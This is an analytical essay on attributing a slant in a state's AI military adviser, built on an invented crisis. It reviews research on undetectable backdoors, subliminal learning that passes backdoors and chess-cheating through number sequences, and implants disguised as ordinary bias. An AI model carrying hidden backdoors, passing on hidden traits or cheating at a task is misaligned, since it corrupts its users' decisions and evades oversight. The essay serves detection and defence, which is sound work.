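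The last column of the table shows the results for a colleague who has spent a career catching spies. The colleague starts with 20% for an implant, scales the other priors down in proportion, and accepts every likelihood in the table. The evidence multiplies the odds of an implant by about 5.9 for both reviewers, which brings the colleague to 60%. The colleague would therefore report that the slant probably came from an implant, while the first reviewer would report that it probably did not. Anyone who accepts the same likelihoods and starts above about 15% will conclude that an implant is more likely than not.

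The reviewers disagree about how often this sort of sabotage happens. None of the tests on State A's adviser measured that, so arguing about the scanner or the replays would not settle their disagreement.

### Where the priors could come from

The reviewers already know that the adviser is slanted, so their prior should be the share of slanted AI advisers whose slant comes from an implant. This can be much higher than the share of all AI advisers that contain an implant. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 1,000 advisers, one has an implant that slants its advice and 20 are slanted for innocent reasons. Implants would then account for one in 21 slanted advisers, or about 5%, compared with 0.1% of all advisers.

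To estimate from experience how often slanted advice comes from an implant, reviewers would need a count of confirmed implants and a count of slanted advisers that had not been tampered with. xAI's account of an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions suggests that insiders do tamper with chatbots, but one case involving a public chatbot isn't enough to estimate a rate for military advisers. A longer list of confirmed cases would also be hard to use, because it would leave out undetected implants and governments might keep the ones they found secret.

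Prior probabilities for the innocent explanations are easier to estimate. Reviewers can test dozens of unrelated models and count how many treat two countries differently. Jensen and colleagues found some difference in all seven of the models they tested, which supports a high prior for biased data. It would be better to count only gaps as large as State A's, since small differences in other models do little to show that biased data could explain a large one.

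Similar crimes, such as sabotage by employees or attacks on software suppliers, offer another rough guide to the prior. These are easier to count, but the comparison is loose because slanting a model may take more skill than stealing its files, and the victim may be less likely to notice. A foreign service would rather slant an AI that advises a ministry facing war than one that drafts parking rules. The prior for State A should therefore probably be higher than the prior for AI advisers in general, though how much higher is mostly guesswork.

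Since guesswork is unavoidable, each reviewer should write down a prior before seeing any test results. Otherwise a reviewer who finds the results sinister may raise the prior to match, counting the same evidence twice. The panel can then average these priors. In the experiment with the 50 analysts, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Averaging helps when people's mistakes differ. If every member of State A's panel has read the same alarming article about foreign sabotage, their priors may all be too high, and averaging won't correct that.

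The panel could also report the factor of 5.9 separately and show where different priors lead. A minister who starts at 1% would reach about 6%, and one who starts at 50% would reach about 85%. This is more honest than reporting a single probability, but it leaves the minister to choose the prior, which is the hardest part of the problem. The factor depends on the likelihoods, so it needs a range as well.

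### Related tests and combined causes

The calculation multiplies the likelihoods as if the tests were independent under each explanation. Suppose the reviewers in the invented case repeat the exercise test twice, calling the crisis a drill and then a rehearsal, and the gap shrinks both times. If they enter these as two new results with the same likelihoods, the probability of an implant rises from 24% to 80%. But a model that becomes even-handed when the crisis is called an "exercise" will probably do the same when it is called a "drill", whatever the cause, so the repeats should raise the probability much less.

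The correct procedure is to ask how probable each new result is given both the explanation and the results so far:

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)$$

If the drill result is 90% likely under every explanation once the exercise result is known, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't favor any explanation. A table with one row per result makes double counting easy because it doesn't show which results are related. Reviewers can reduce the risk by grouping related tests and giving each group a single likelihood under each explanation.

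The percentages also assume that exactly one of the five explanations is true, but biased data may produce a mild slant that an implant then strengthens. Listing every combination of one or more of the five causes would give 31 explanations, and Heuer thought that more than seven may be unmanageable. Reviewers could instead ask whether there was an implant, alone or with other causes, and ask separately how much of the slant it explains. They would then have to raise the prior for an implant to include the mixed cases. They would also have to reconsider its likelihoods, because a weak implant in an already biased model would leave fainter traces.

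An implant made of planted documents poses a different problem because it works by biasing the data. Suppose half the 5% prior belongs to hidden backdoors, with the likelihoods in the table, and half to planted documents that behave exactly like ordinary biased data. The probability of an implant after the tests is then about 16% instead of 24%, and planted documents account for only 3 points of it. Honest bias was 18 times as likely as planted documents before the tests and remains so afterwards, because both would produce the same results. Only evidence about who wrote the documents, and why, could change that ratio.

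An explanation left off the list has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The five explanations all assume that the adviser was wrong to treat State B differently. The reviewers should add a separate row for the possibility that it was right, even if State A's ministry would find that awkward to publish after losing a standoff.

### Who gained from the crisis

People naturally ask who gained from a disaster, but it is easy to find several answers. In the invented case, States B and D both had possible reasons to want the crisis, State C could gain from its neighbours' distraction, and the contractor might sell the ministry more software.

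Suppose, using made-up figures, that at least one other state gains from every crisis caused by an implant and from 90% of crises with other causes. Finding that some state gained would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Even if the 24% probability of an implant were split equally among States B, C and D alone, each would have an 8% probability of having planted it. State D may also have profited from a war it neither wanted nor foresaw, so its gain doesn't show that it planned the war.

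The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, describes several habits of thought that make motive seem a stronger explanation than it is. People see plans and conspiracies where there were accidents and blunders. They overestimate how often other people's actions are aimed at them, and they expect large events to have large causes. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about where German bombs would fall, and some chose where to live accordingly. After the war, the clusters of hits turned out to be close to random. The Germans did have intended targets, but these changed over time and the bombs often missed.

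An official of State A is in much the same position as those Londoners. State D may well have wanted a war between its rivals, and may even have tried to start one, without having tampered with the adviser. The same hostile sentence in the training data could lead to a clumsy memo in a quiet year and to the sinking of a ship during a standoff, so an unbalanced collection of news reports could be the cause even if a sinking seems too serious to blame on one.

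Opportunity usually rules out more suspects than motive does. Many states may have wanted this crisis, but far fewer people could have changed State D's base model before the contractor received it. Motive is more useful when reviewers turn it into a prediction, as with the test questions in which State D would plainly lose from a war. Reviewers should agree on how likely restraint would be under each explanation before running the test, because afterwards anyone convinced of State D's guilt could treat either answer as confirmation.

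## When the evidence cannot settle the matter

In the invented case, one reviewer puts the probability of an implant at 24% and a colleague puts it at 60%. More evidence should bring them closer together, but three kinds of limit can keep them from getting it. A limit of principle means that no test could work. A limit of technique means that nobody has built a good enough test yet, and a limit of access means that the evidence exists but the reviewers can't see or use it. State A can keep a copy of the weights until techniques improve, and it can bargain for access, but neither will help with a limit of principle.

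### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, given certain assumptions from cryptography. The proofs concern classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Whoever plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that lets them reverse the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input very slightly.

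"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ one from the backdooring procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, satisfies

$$\left| \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

$n$ measures the size of the problem, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For large $n$, an efficient test would therefore flag the honest classifier almost exactly as often as the backdoored one.

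There are two main theorems, one for each level of access:

- Black-box: if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient test can tell from it by questioning the classifier. Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.
- White-box: if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then a backdoor exists for random Fourier features, an older training method that produces a simple network with one hidden layer. No efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with a complete description of the classifier, and this holds whatever data the classifier learns from.

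A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The white-box theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about a lattice's shortest vectors is too hard even for a quantum computer to solve efficiently. The assumptions behind both theorems are unproven, though much of modern cryptography relies on them.

The white-box result shows that training records can fail to reveal a backdoor. An attacker can use the agreed training method and data and tamper only with the method's random numbers. Even disclosing those numbers would not expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that whoever uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor.

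But the proofs cover only part of State A's problem. An undetectable backdoor must almost never switch on for ordinary inputs, or ordinary testing would show a difference. State A's adviser leans further towards escalation when the crisis involves State B, which any tester could discover by asking it about different crises. The reviewers also have the 40 prompts from the standoff. If someone with a key had altered some of them to trigger a backdoor, replaying them should trigger it again. In the white-box version, an observer who has seen one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on any other input. The proofs matter more if State A wants to keep using the adviser, because it might contain another backdoor that no scan would find.

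*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. For language models, it also assumes a steganographic function, which can hide information in ordinary-looking text. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical" and think it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure.

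None of this shows that an undetectable backdoor can exist in an adviser whose developer trained it in the usual way and handed over ordinary weights. It also doesn't show that such a backdoor could tilt advice on a whole subject, or that a white-box undetectable backdoor would survive a contractor's fine-tuning. A ministry could refuse to buy an obfuscated model, although a supplier may have an honest reason for obfuscating it, such as protecting trade secrets. These backdoors limit what can be detected even in principle, but so far only in models much simpler or stranger than State A's adviser.

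### Harmless-looking data that pass on a trait

Reviewers who search training data for the source of a slant assume that the examples behind it will look related to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception, known as subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student, another copy of the same model, only on the numbers the teacher produced. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before the training.

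Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The student trained on number sequences with no names or French. It still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and on none with a male name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not trained on.

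The result depended on the setup. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text does. Training on the text alone also worked, but that version used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000 and a different kind of teacher. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without that training.

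Other studies suggest more ways a slant could reach State A's adviser. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a preference for tigers passed through ordinary text that a biased model had only paraphrased. A contractor who has a model tidy up honest staff papers might therefore pass on that model's slant. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, though not in all of the 48 combinations it covers. The training records would then contain the biased model's scores but none of its writing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so reviewers who look only for a source with exactly the adviser's slant could miss the actual source.

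So clean-looking data no longer prove that a supplier is innocent. They don't suggest guilt either, because a developer that uses last year's model to write training examples for this year's may pass on a slant that nobody at the company has noticed.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In their tests, the effect was generally strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the hidden instructions. One student, fine-tuned under a Qwen model's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same instructions but in only 12.9% without any. The baseline was 8.9%. The successful students in *Beyond Owls*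 also learned through LoRA, so those experiments don't rule out LoRA as the cause.

If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning is an unlikely cause of the gap in State D's base model, because developers normally train all of a base model's weights. It could still matter for the contractor's fine-tuning. The dependence on instructions could also mislead reviewers. If they replay the prompts without the ministry's hidden instructions and the slant disappears, they may blame the instructions for a slant that is in the weights.

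The search for a biased teacher should probably start with the supplier's own earlier models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though it cites work in which a trait passed between different models.

A method for finding such traits without knowing them beforehand appeared in October 2026. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have the teacher write datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tune the same base model on each. The tasks call on different skills, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait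 is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to the directions in which the datasets differ. When the researchers amplified the remaining direction in a model, its answers about other topics began to mention the trait.

They tested this on preferences for animals, and a military adviser would be harder to test. The formula always produces some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. Hostility to State B might well help a model imitate the papers of a ministry that distrusts State B, in which case the method could not separate the trait from the skill. State A's reviewers would also need several datasets from the same teacher, which the supplier may refuse to provide. Still, the difficulty of detecting subliminal learning looks like a limit of technique,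 which researchers are already reducing.

### An implant that looks like an ordinary bias

Examining a model cannot always show whether a bias was implanted or accidental. Suppose an employee of State D's developer wants the adviser to distrust State B, and adds the archive of a newspaper from a country hostile to State B to the training data. A careless colleague might have added the same archive because it was free. With the same data and the same random numbers, training would produce the same weights in both cases.

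This fundamental limit does not depend on any cryptographic assumption, and it is probably a bigger problem for State A than undetectable backdoors. It affects only whether the reviewers can establish intent, since they could still show that the archive caused the gap.

A deliberate weakness in software can look just like a mistake. One example is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that relies on two fixed constants. The US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number for predicting the output. They did not claim that anyone had done so. In 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had weakened the standard on purpose.

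Goldwasser and colleagues call Dual EC a backdoor without qualification, and many cryptographers would agree. But nobody has published the secret number, and the agency has never publicly admitted to having it, so a determined defender can still call the constants a blunder. People became more suspicious between 2007 and 2013 because of documents from inside the agency, not because anything about the mathematics had changed.

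### Evidence that others hold

State A can't search offices in State D, so it depends on what the developer there chooses to hand over. That may be only a report on the developer's own investigation, and State A could check it no better than outsiders could check xAI's account of the unauthorised change to Grok.

Allies may also hold evidence back. Suppose in the invented case that an allied intelligence service intercepts a message in which an official of State D mentions the adviser. The service may share its conclusion but not the message, because the wording would reveal whose phone it taps. State A's reviewers then can't check whether the official wrote the message before or after the model's training, or whether the official was in a position to know anything about it. A second ally that reports the same conclusion may be relying on the same intercept.

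State A may be unable to use even its own evidence in public. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a study of how investigators identify hackers, Rid and Buchanan (2014) warn that publishing intelligence can harm sources and methods. They describe an October 2012 speech in which US defence secretary Leon Panetta mentioned a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press widely took this as an accusation, although he offered no evidence of a link. A 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers was far more specific about the victims and the stolen data, but it too contained very few forensic details.

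Publication can also alert suspects. When the security firm Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, the operators shut it down within an hour. Rid and Buchanan still favour more openness than officials are used to, because details make an accusation more credible and let outside experts improve on it.

These are all limits on access, and State A can reduce some of them. For example, it could show the intercept to a small panel of foreign judges who publish only their verdict, if the ally agrees and enough governments trust the judges.

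### The argument from cyber attribution

Many experts used to think that nobody could reliably trace cyber attacks, because hackers work through other people's computers and can fake clues such as language settings and working hours. They thought only a redesign of the internet could fully solve the problem.

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have, and how careful the attacker is. Governments invest more in it when the damage is greater. Malicious code rarely reveals a motive, so investigators look for one elsewhere, such as in intercepted calls or emails among the people who ordered the operation.

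In 1998, for example, US officials discovered that spies had been taking data from military and research networks. Investigators in the case, called Moonlight Maze, started with the digital traces, then added intercepted signals, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In a later case, a CrowdStrike researcher started with a hacker's alias, found a name in registration records, and used the man's online photos to link him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Egloff also notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed a lot of the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom.

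The same approach could expose an implant. The people behind it may need accomplices and money, and any of them might defect, boast or make a mistake. Testing could also give them away. Rid and Buchanan point out that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, needed centrifuges of the same model to test it on, which narrowed the list of suspects. Similarly, someone who slanted State D's base model would probably have tried it on questions about State B before release, and the developer's logs may have recorded those tests. Accident would also be a poor explanation if the developer has supplied several ministries and each one's adviser leans against whichever country State D wants to weaken.

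One good piece of outside evidence could outweigh all the tests on the model. In the invented case, suppose that State A's intelligence service would find an incriminating message in 30% of cases with an implant and, because of forgeries, idle boasts and failed plans, in 1% of cases without one. Finding a message would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise the first reviewer's estimate from 24% to about 90%. The name test, the scan and the exercise test together multiplied the odds by only about 5.9. Finding no message would have a ratio of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, and would lower the estimate only from 24% to 18%, so the search could do little to clear State D's developer.

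The comparison with hacking also has a serious weakness. An intrusion is usually deliberate, so investigators can begin by asking who did it, but an AI adviser may be slanted without anyone having intended it. Hackers also need servers and often reuse their tools, which helps investigators link attacks, whereas someone who adds documents to a training set may do it only once, as part of their normal job. Rid and Buchanan's examples are mostly solved cases, and they acknowledge that the most convincing evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or oversight, so we can't tell from these examples how often a careful attacker escapes.

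Evidence from outside the model would help more with some obstacles than with others:

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What outside evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| A provably undetectable backdoor | Principle, for the models that the proofs cover | Reveal it anyway, if someone who knows about the key talks |
| A trait that passes through harmless-looking data | Technique | Show which teacher model the developer used, and whether anyone chose it for its slant |
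| An implant identical to an ordinary bias | Principle, if reviewers examine only the model | Show intent, through orders, payments or a repeated pattern |
| A supplier that controls its own records | Access | Get round the supplier, through a former employee or an intercept |
| Intelligence that State A can't check or publish | Access | Very little, since more secret evidence raises the same problem |

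Gathering this evidence also takes time, and Rid and Buchanan warn that in serious cases political events may move faster than the investigation. The standoff in the invented case lasted only twelve days. State A's leaders may want to respond to the sinking before anyone has questioned employees in State D.

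## Retaliating on an uncertain finding

In the invented case, State A's leaders want to respond to State D while their reviewers still disagree about whether there was an implant. International law limits what they may do but provides little guidance on how sure they need to be.

### When a state may take countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act, such as freezing another state's assets, that would normally breach a state's international obligations but is lawful as a response to the other state's wrongdoing. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under the Articles, a state can take countermeasures only against a state that has committed an internationally wrongful act, which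 means conduct that is attributable to that state and breaches one of its international obligations.

A state is responsible for its organs, such as an intelligence service, even if an officer exceeds their orders. It is also responsible for private people and firms that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If State D's intelligence service told an employee of the developer to add slanted documents, State D would be responsible. If the employee did it on their own initiative, out of patriotism, State D would not be responsible unless it later adopted the act as its own. General support isn't enough, so proof that State D subsidises the developer would not by itself make State D responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for everything the contra rebels did in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and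 equipped them.

In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) adds further limits. Before taking countermeasures, State A would have to demand that State D comply with its obligations, and it would have to offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of any use of force. They must aim to make State D stop and repair the harm, not to punish State D. State A has presumably stopped using the adviser, so State D may have nothing left to stop. The measures could then aim only at reparation, such as compensation.

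A state that relies on its own judgement of the facts "does so at its own risk", according to the commission. If State A froze State D's assets and the slant turned out to be an accident, State A would have broken the law, even if its mistake was honest.

The Articles set no standard of proof, and international courts have not fixed one, although they tend to demand stronger proof for more serious charges. In 2003, for example, the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that it acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil installations after a US warship struck a mine in the Gulf in 1988. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The standard for countermeasures, which exclude force, may be lower.

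In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for how states use information technology. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes them as voluntary and non-binding. Under one of them, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. The experts' later report, United Nations (2021), notes that accusations of wrongful acts should be substantiated, and that tracing an activity to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In United Nations (2025), states recalled that they had agreed to be guided by such reports.

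"Substantiated" doesn't specify how much evidence a state should show or to whom. The United Kingdom holds that no law obliges a state to publish its evidence. UNIDIR (2023) divides attribution into technical, legal and political aspects, which would help State A's leaders see what they still lack. Their reviewers may be able to show who changed the model, but the leaders would still face the legal question of whether that person's act counts as State D's and the political question of whether to say so in public.

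### Would slanting another state's advice be unlawful?

State A can take countermeasures only if slanting the advice it received breached international law, which is unclear. The governments and experts cited below were writing mainly about hacking, so applying their views to an AI adviser involves some guesswork.

The rule against intervention probably offers the best case for a breach. It forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide freely. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice counted foreign policy among those matters, so a decision on whether to escalate a standoff should qualify. Coercion is harder to show. In 2019, the Dutch government described it as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. State A's staff were free to ignore the adviser, and a government that acts on a lie still makes its own choice.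 New Zealand's 2020 position, that coercion can be subtle and indirect, is more favourable to State A.

Another view is that the slant breached State A's sovereignty. France said in 2019 that another state may breach its sovereignty by entering French computer systems without authorisation or by causing effects on French territory by digital means. The United Kingdom has held since 2018 that there is no such separate rule for cyber operations. Even on the French view, if State D altered the model at home and State A then bought it, there was no unauthorised entry, so State A could rely only on the effects.

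State D might reply that this was espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used may be. Even very large operations can count as espionage. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* describes the SolarWinds intrusion as "espionage of unprecedented scale". But espionage normally means collecting information, which would cover reading State A's questions. Changing the answers goes well beyond that.

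If slanting the advice was lawful, State A can still respond with retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as limiting diplomatic relations or withdrawing voluntary aid. Retorsion doesn't require a wrongful act, so a mistake would not make State A legally responsible, but it could still ruin relations with an innocent state.

### How better detection can weaken deterrence

A state that never retaliates without proof may encourage others to slant its advisers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem with a mathematical model of several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees a possibly misleading signal and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

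The defender can make three kinds of mistake, all of which have happened in cyber conflict:

- Missing an attack. While the Stuxnet malware was damaging their centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.
- A false alarm. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. Hackers working for its own Michigan branch had staged it as a test.
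- Misidentification. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks and went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, the defender receives a benefit $y$ from retaliating against a guilty state, and $y - 1$, a loss, from retaliating against an innocent one. If $\beta$ is the probability that the suspect is guilty, given the signal, the defender should retaliate when

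$$\beta > 1 - y$$

The attackers know this. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the other attackers less, so they can attack more safely even without imitating that state.

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which better detection leads to more attacks. Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and all the numbers are illustrative. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, but half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and half look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. About 76% of the attacks that look Israeli are Israeli, and all the attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

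Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli too, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can.

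Better evidence can also backfire by making ordinary evidence look weak. In another example, the United States retaliates with some probability against attacks that come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which it can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the United States is now more inclined to suspect a false alarm. As a result, North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%.

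Something similar could happen with AI advisers. If State A had a scanner that sometimes found undeniable proof of an implant, its leaders might wait for it every time, and anyone whose implant escaped the scanner would be safer from retaliation than before. These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect, which is plausible for scanners because researchers often publish them.

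Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. One is reducing false alarms, because each remaining alarm is then more likely to be real. For a ministry, this would mean finding accidental slants before a crisis. If about 5% of slanted advisers have an implant, as in the earlier illustration, removing half the innocent slants would raise their share to about 9%.

### When a third state gains from the quarrel

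An attacker may also try to frame someone. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others, and it prefers to imitate aggressive states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a policy essay by the same three researchers, describes a hypothetical theft of fighter-jet plans from an American contractor. The evidence points to China, but others could easily have made it look that way.

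In the model, attackers imitate others only to avoid retaliation. Baliga and colleagues assume that no attacker cares whether another suffers retaliation. This assumption doesn't suit the invented case, where State C might benefit if State A retaliated against State D. State C would then have a reason to plant evidence against State D even if it didn't need to avoid retaliation itself. In the model, a defender that is readier to retaliate always suffers fewer attacks, but that readiness could encourage attacks from a state like State C.

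State C might not have to tamper with the adviser. It could wait for an accidental slant to cause a crisis, then forge a message in which an official of State D takes credit for the slant. Earlier in the invented case, such a message had a likelihood ratio of 30. If State C's forgeries made such a message ten times as likely when there was no implant, the ratio would fall to 3.

### How sure State A needs to be

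Let $p$ be the probability that State D is guilty, $C_a$ the cost of retaliating if it is innocent, and $C_i$ the cost of doing nothing if it is guilty. Retaliating has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_a$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_i$. State A should therefore retaliate only if

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_i}$$

If wrongful retaliation is nine times as bad as a missed response, the threshold for retaliating is 90% confidence in the finding. This is the rule in Baliga and colleagues' model with $y = 0.1$.

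In the invented case, the more suspicious reviewer puts the probability of an implant at 60%. Suppose that, if there was one, the chance that State D ordered it is 70%. The probability that State D is guilty is then

$$0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.42$$

or 42%, less than half of what State A needs. For the reviewer who started from 24%, it is about 17%.

Further tests on the model might not help much. Even if the reviewers proved that there was an implant, the probability that State D ordered it would rise only to 70%, unless the proof also revealed who was behind it. To reach 90%, State A would need to be about 95% sure that there was an implant and about 95% sure that, if so, State D ordered it. State D would also be legally responsible for an intelligence officer who exceeded instructions, so the probability that it is responsible may be slightly higher. But countermeasures also depend on whether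 slanting the advice was unlawful. If State A's lawyers give that a 50% chance, the probability that countermeasures would be justified falls from 42% to 21%.

The ratio of nine to one is a political judgement. Someone who worries about encouraging further attacks will see more harm in doing nothing. But even if the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, still above 42%. Retaliation at 42% would make sense only if wrongly retaliating did less than about three-quarters as much harm as wrongly doing nothing, which is hard to believe if retaliation could start a war.

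The formula also compares acting now with never acting, whereas State A can usually wait. Responding a year later may deter less, but State A would know more by then. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender benefits from committing to a policy beforehand. The best policy is to retaliate more after some signals but sometimes less when attribution is particularly ambiguous. If State A had announced in peacetime what evidence it would require, its leaders would find it harder to lower the standard while the public was angry about the ship.

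### Responses that need less certainty

The same formula gives a lower threshold for a response that does less damage if State D is innocent. Each ratio in the table compares the damage from making a response if State D is innocent with the damage from not making it if State D is guilty. All the figures are invented.

| Response | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private demand for records and an explanation | 1 to 9 | 10% |
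| Joint inquiry | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Public disclosure of the slant, without blame | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Expelling diplomats | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Public accusation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Countermeasures | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The first three responses are reasonable at 42%, but only the private demand is reasonable at 17%, so the two reviewers could at least agree on that demand. In it, State A could ask State D to preserve the developer's training records and let a neutral body search them. State A would also have to make a demand before taking countermeasures, so starting with one leaves its other options open.

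A joint inquiry would need State D's cooperation, which an innocent state has some reason to give. There is a precedent from 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them. Britain was furious, but the two governments let an international commission establish the facts, and Russia paid compensation. An inquiry into an AI adviser would be harder, because the crucial evidence may be secret and State D could have altered it.

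If State A disclosed the slant without blaming anyone, other governments could test their own advisers for it. That would protect them and might reveal a pattern pointing to one culprit. But State A would have to admit that it had followed bad advice, and many people would blame State D anyway once they learned who supplied the base model.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a less destructive weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it in place of a stronger one. Milder responses raise the same concern if State A is 95% sure and chooses a private complaint to avoid trouble. If State A is 42% sure, it should not be taking countermeasures anyway, so the alternative to a private demand is doing nothing.

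### The US–China incident channel

A private demand is easier to make if the two governments already have a channel for it. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that China wrote of AI incidents and the White House of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence.

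The White House gave no start date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A slanted adviser fits neither category well, because the slant may come from ordinary training, and tampering would be an attack on an AI system that did not necessarily use AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

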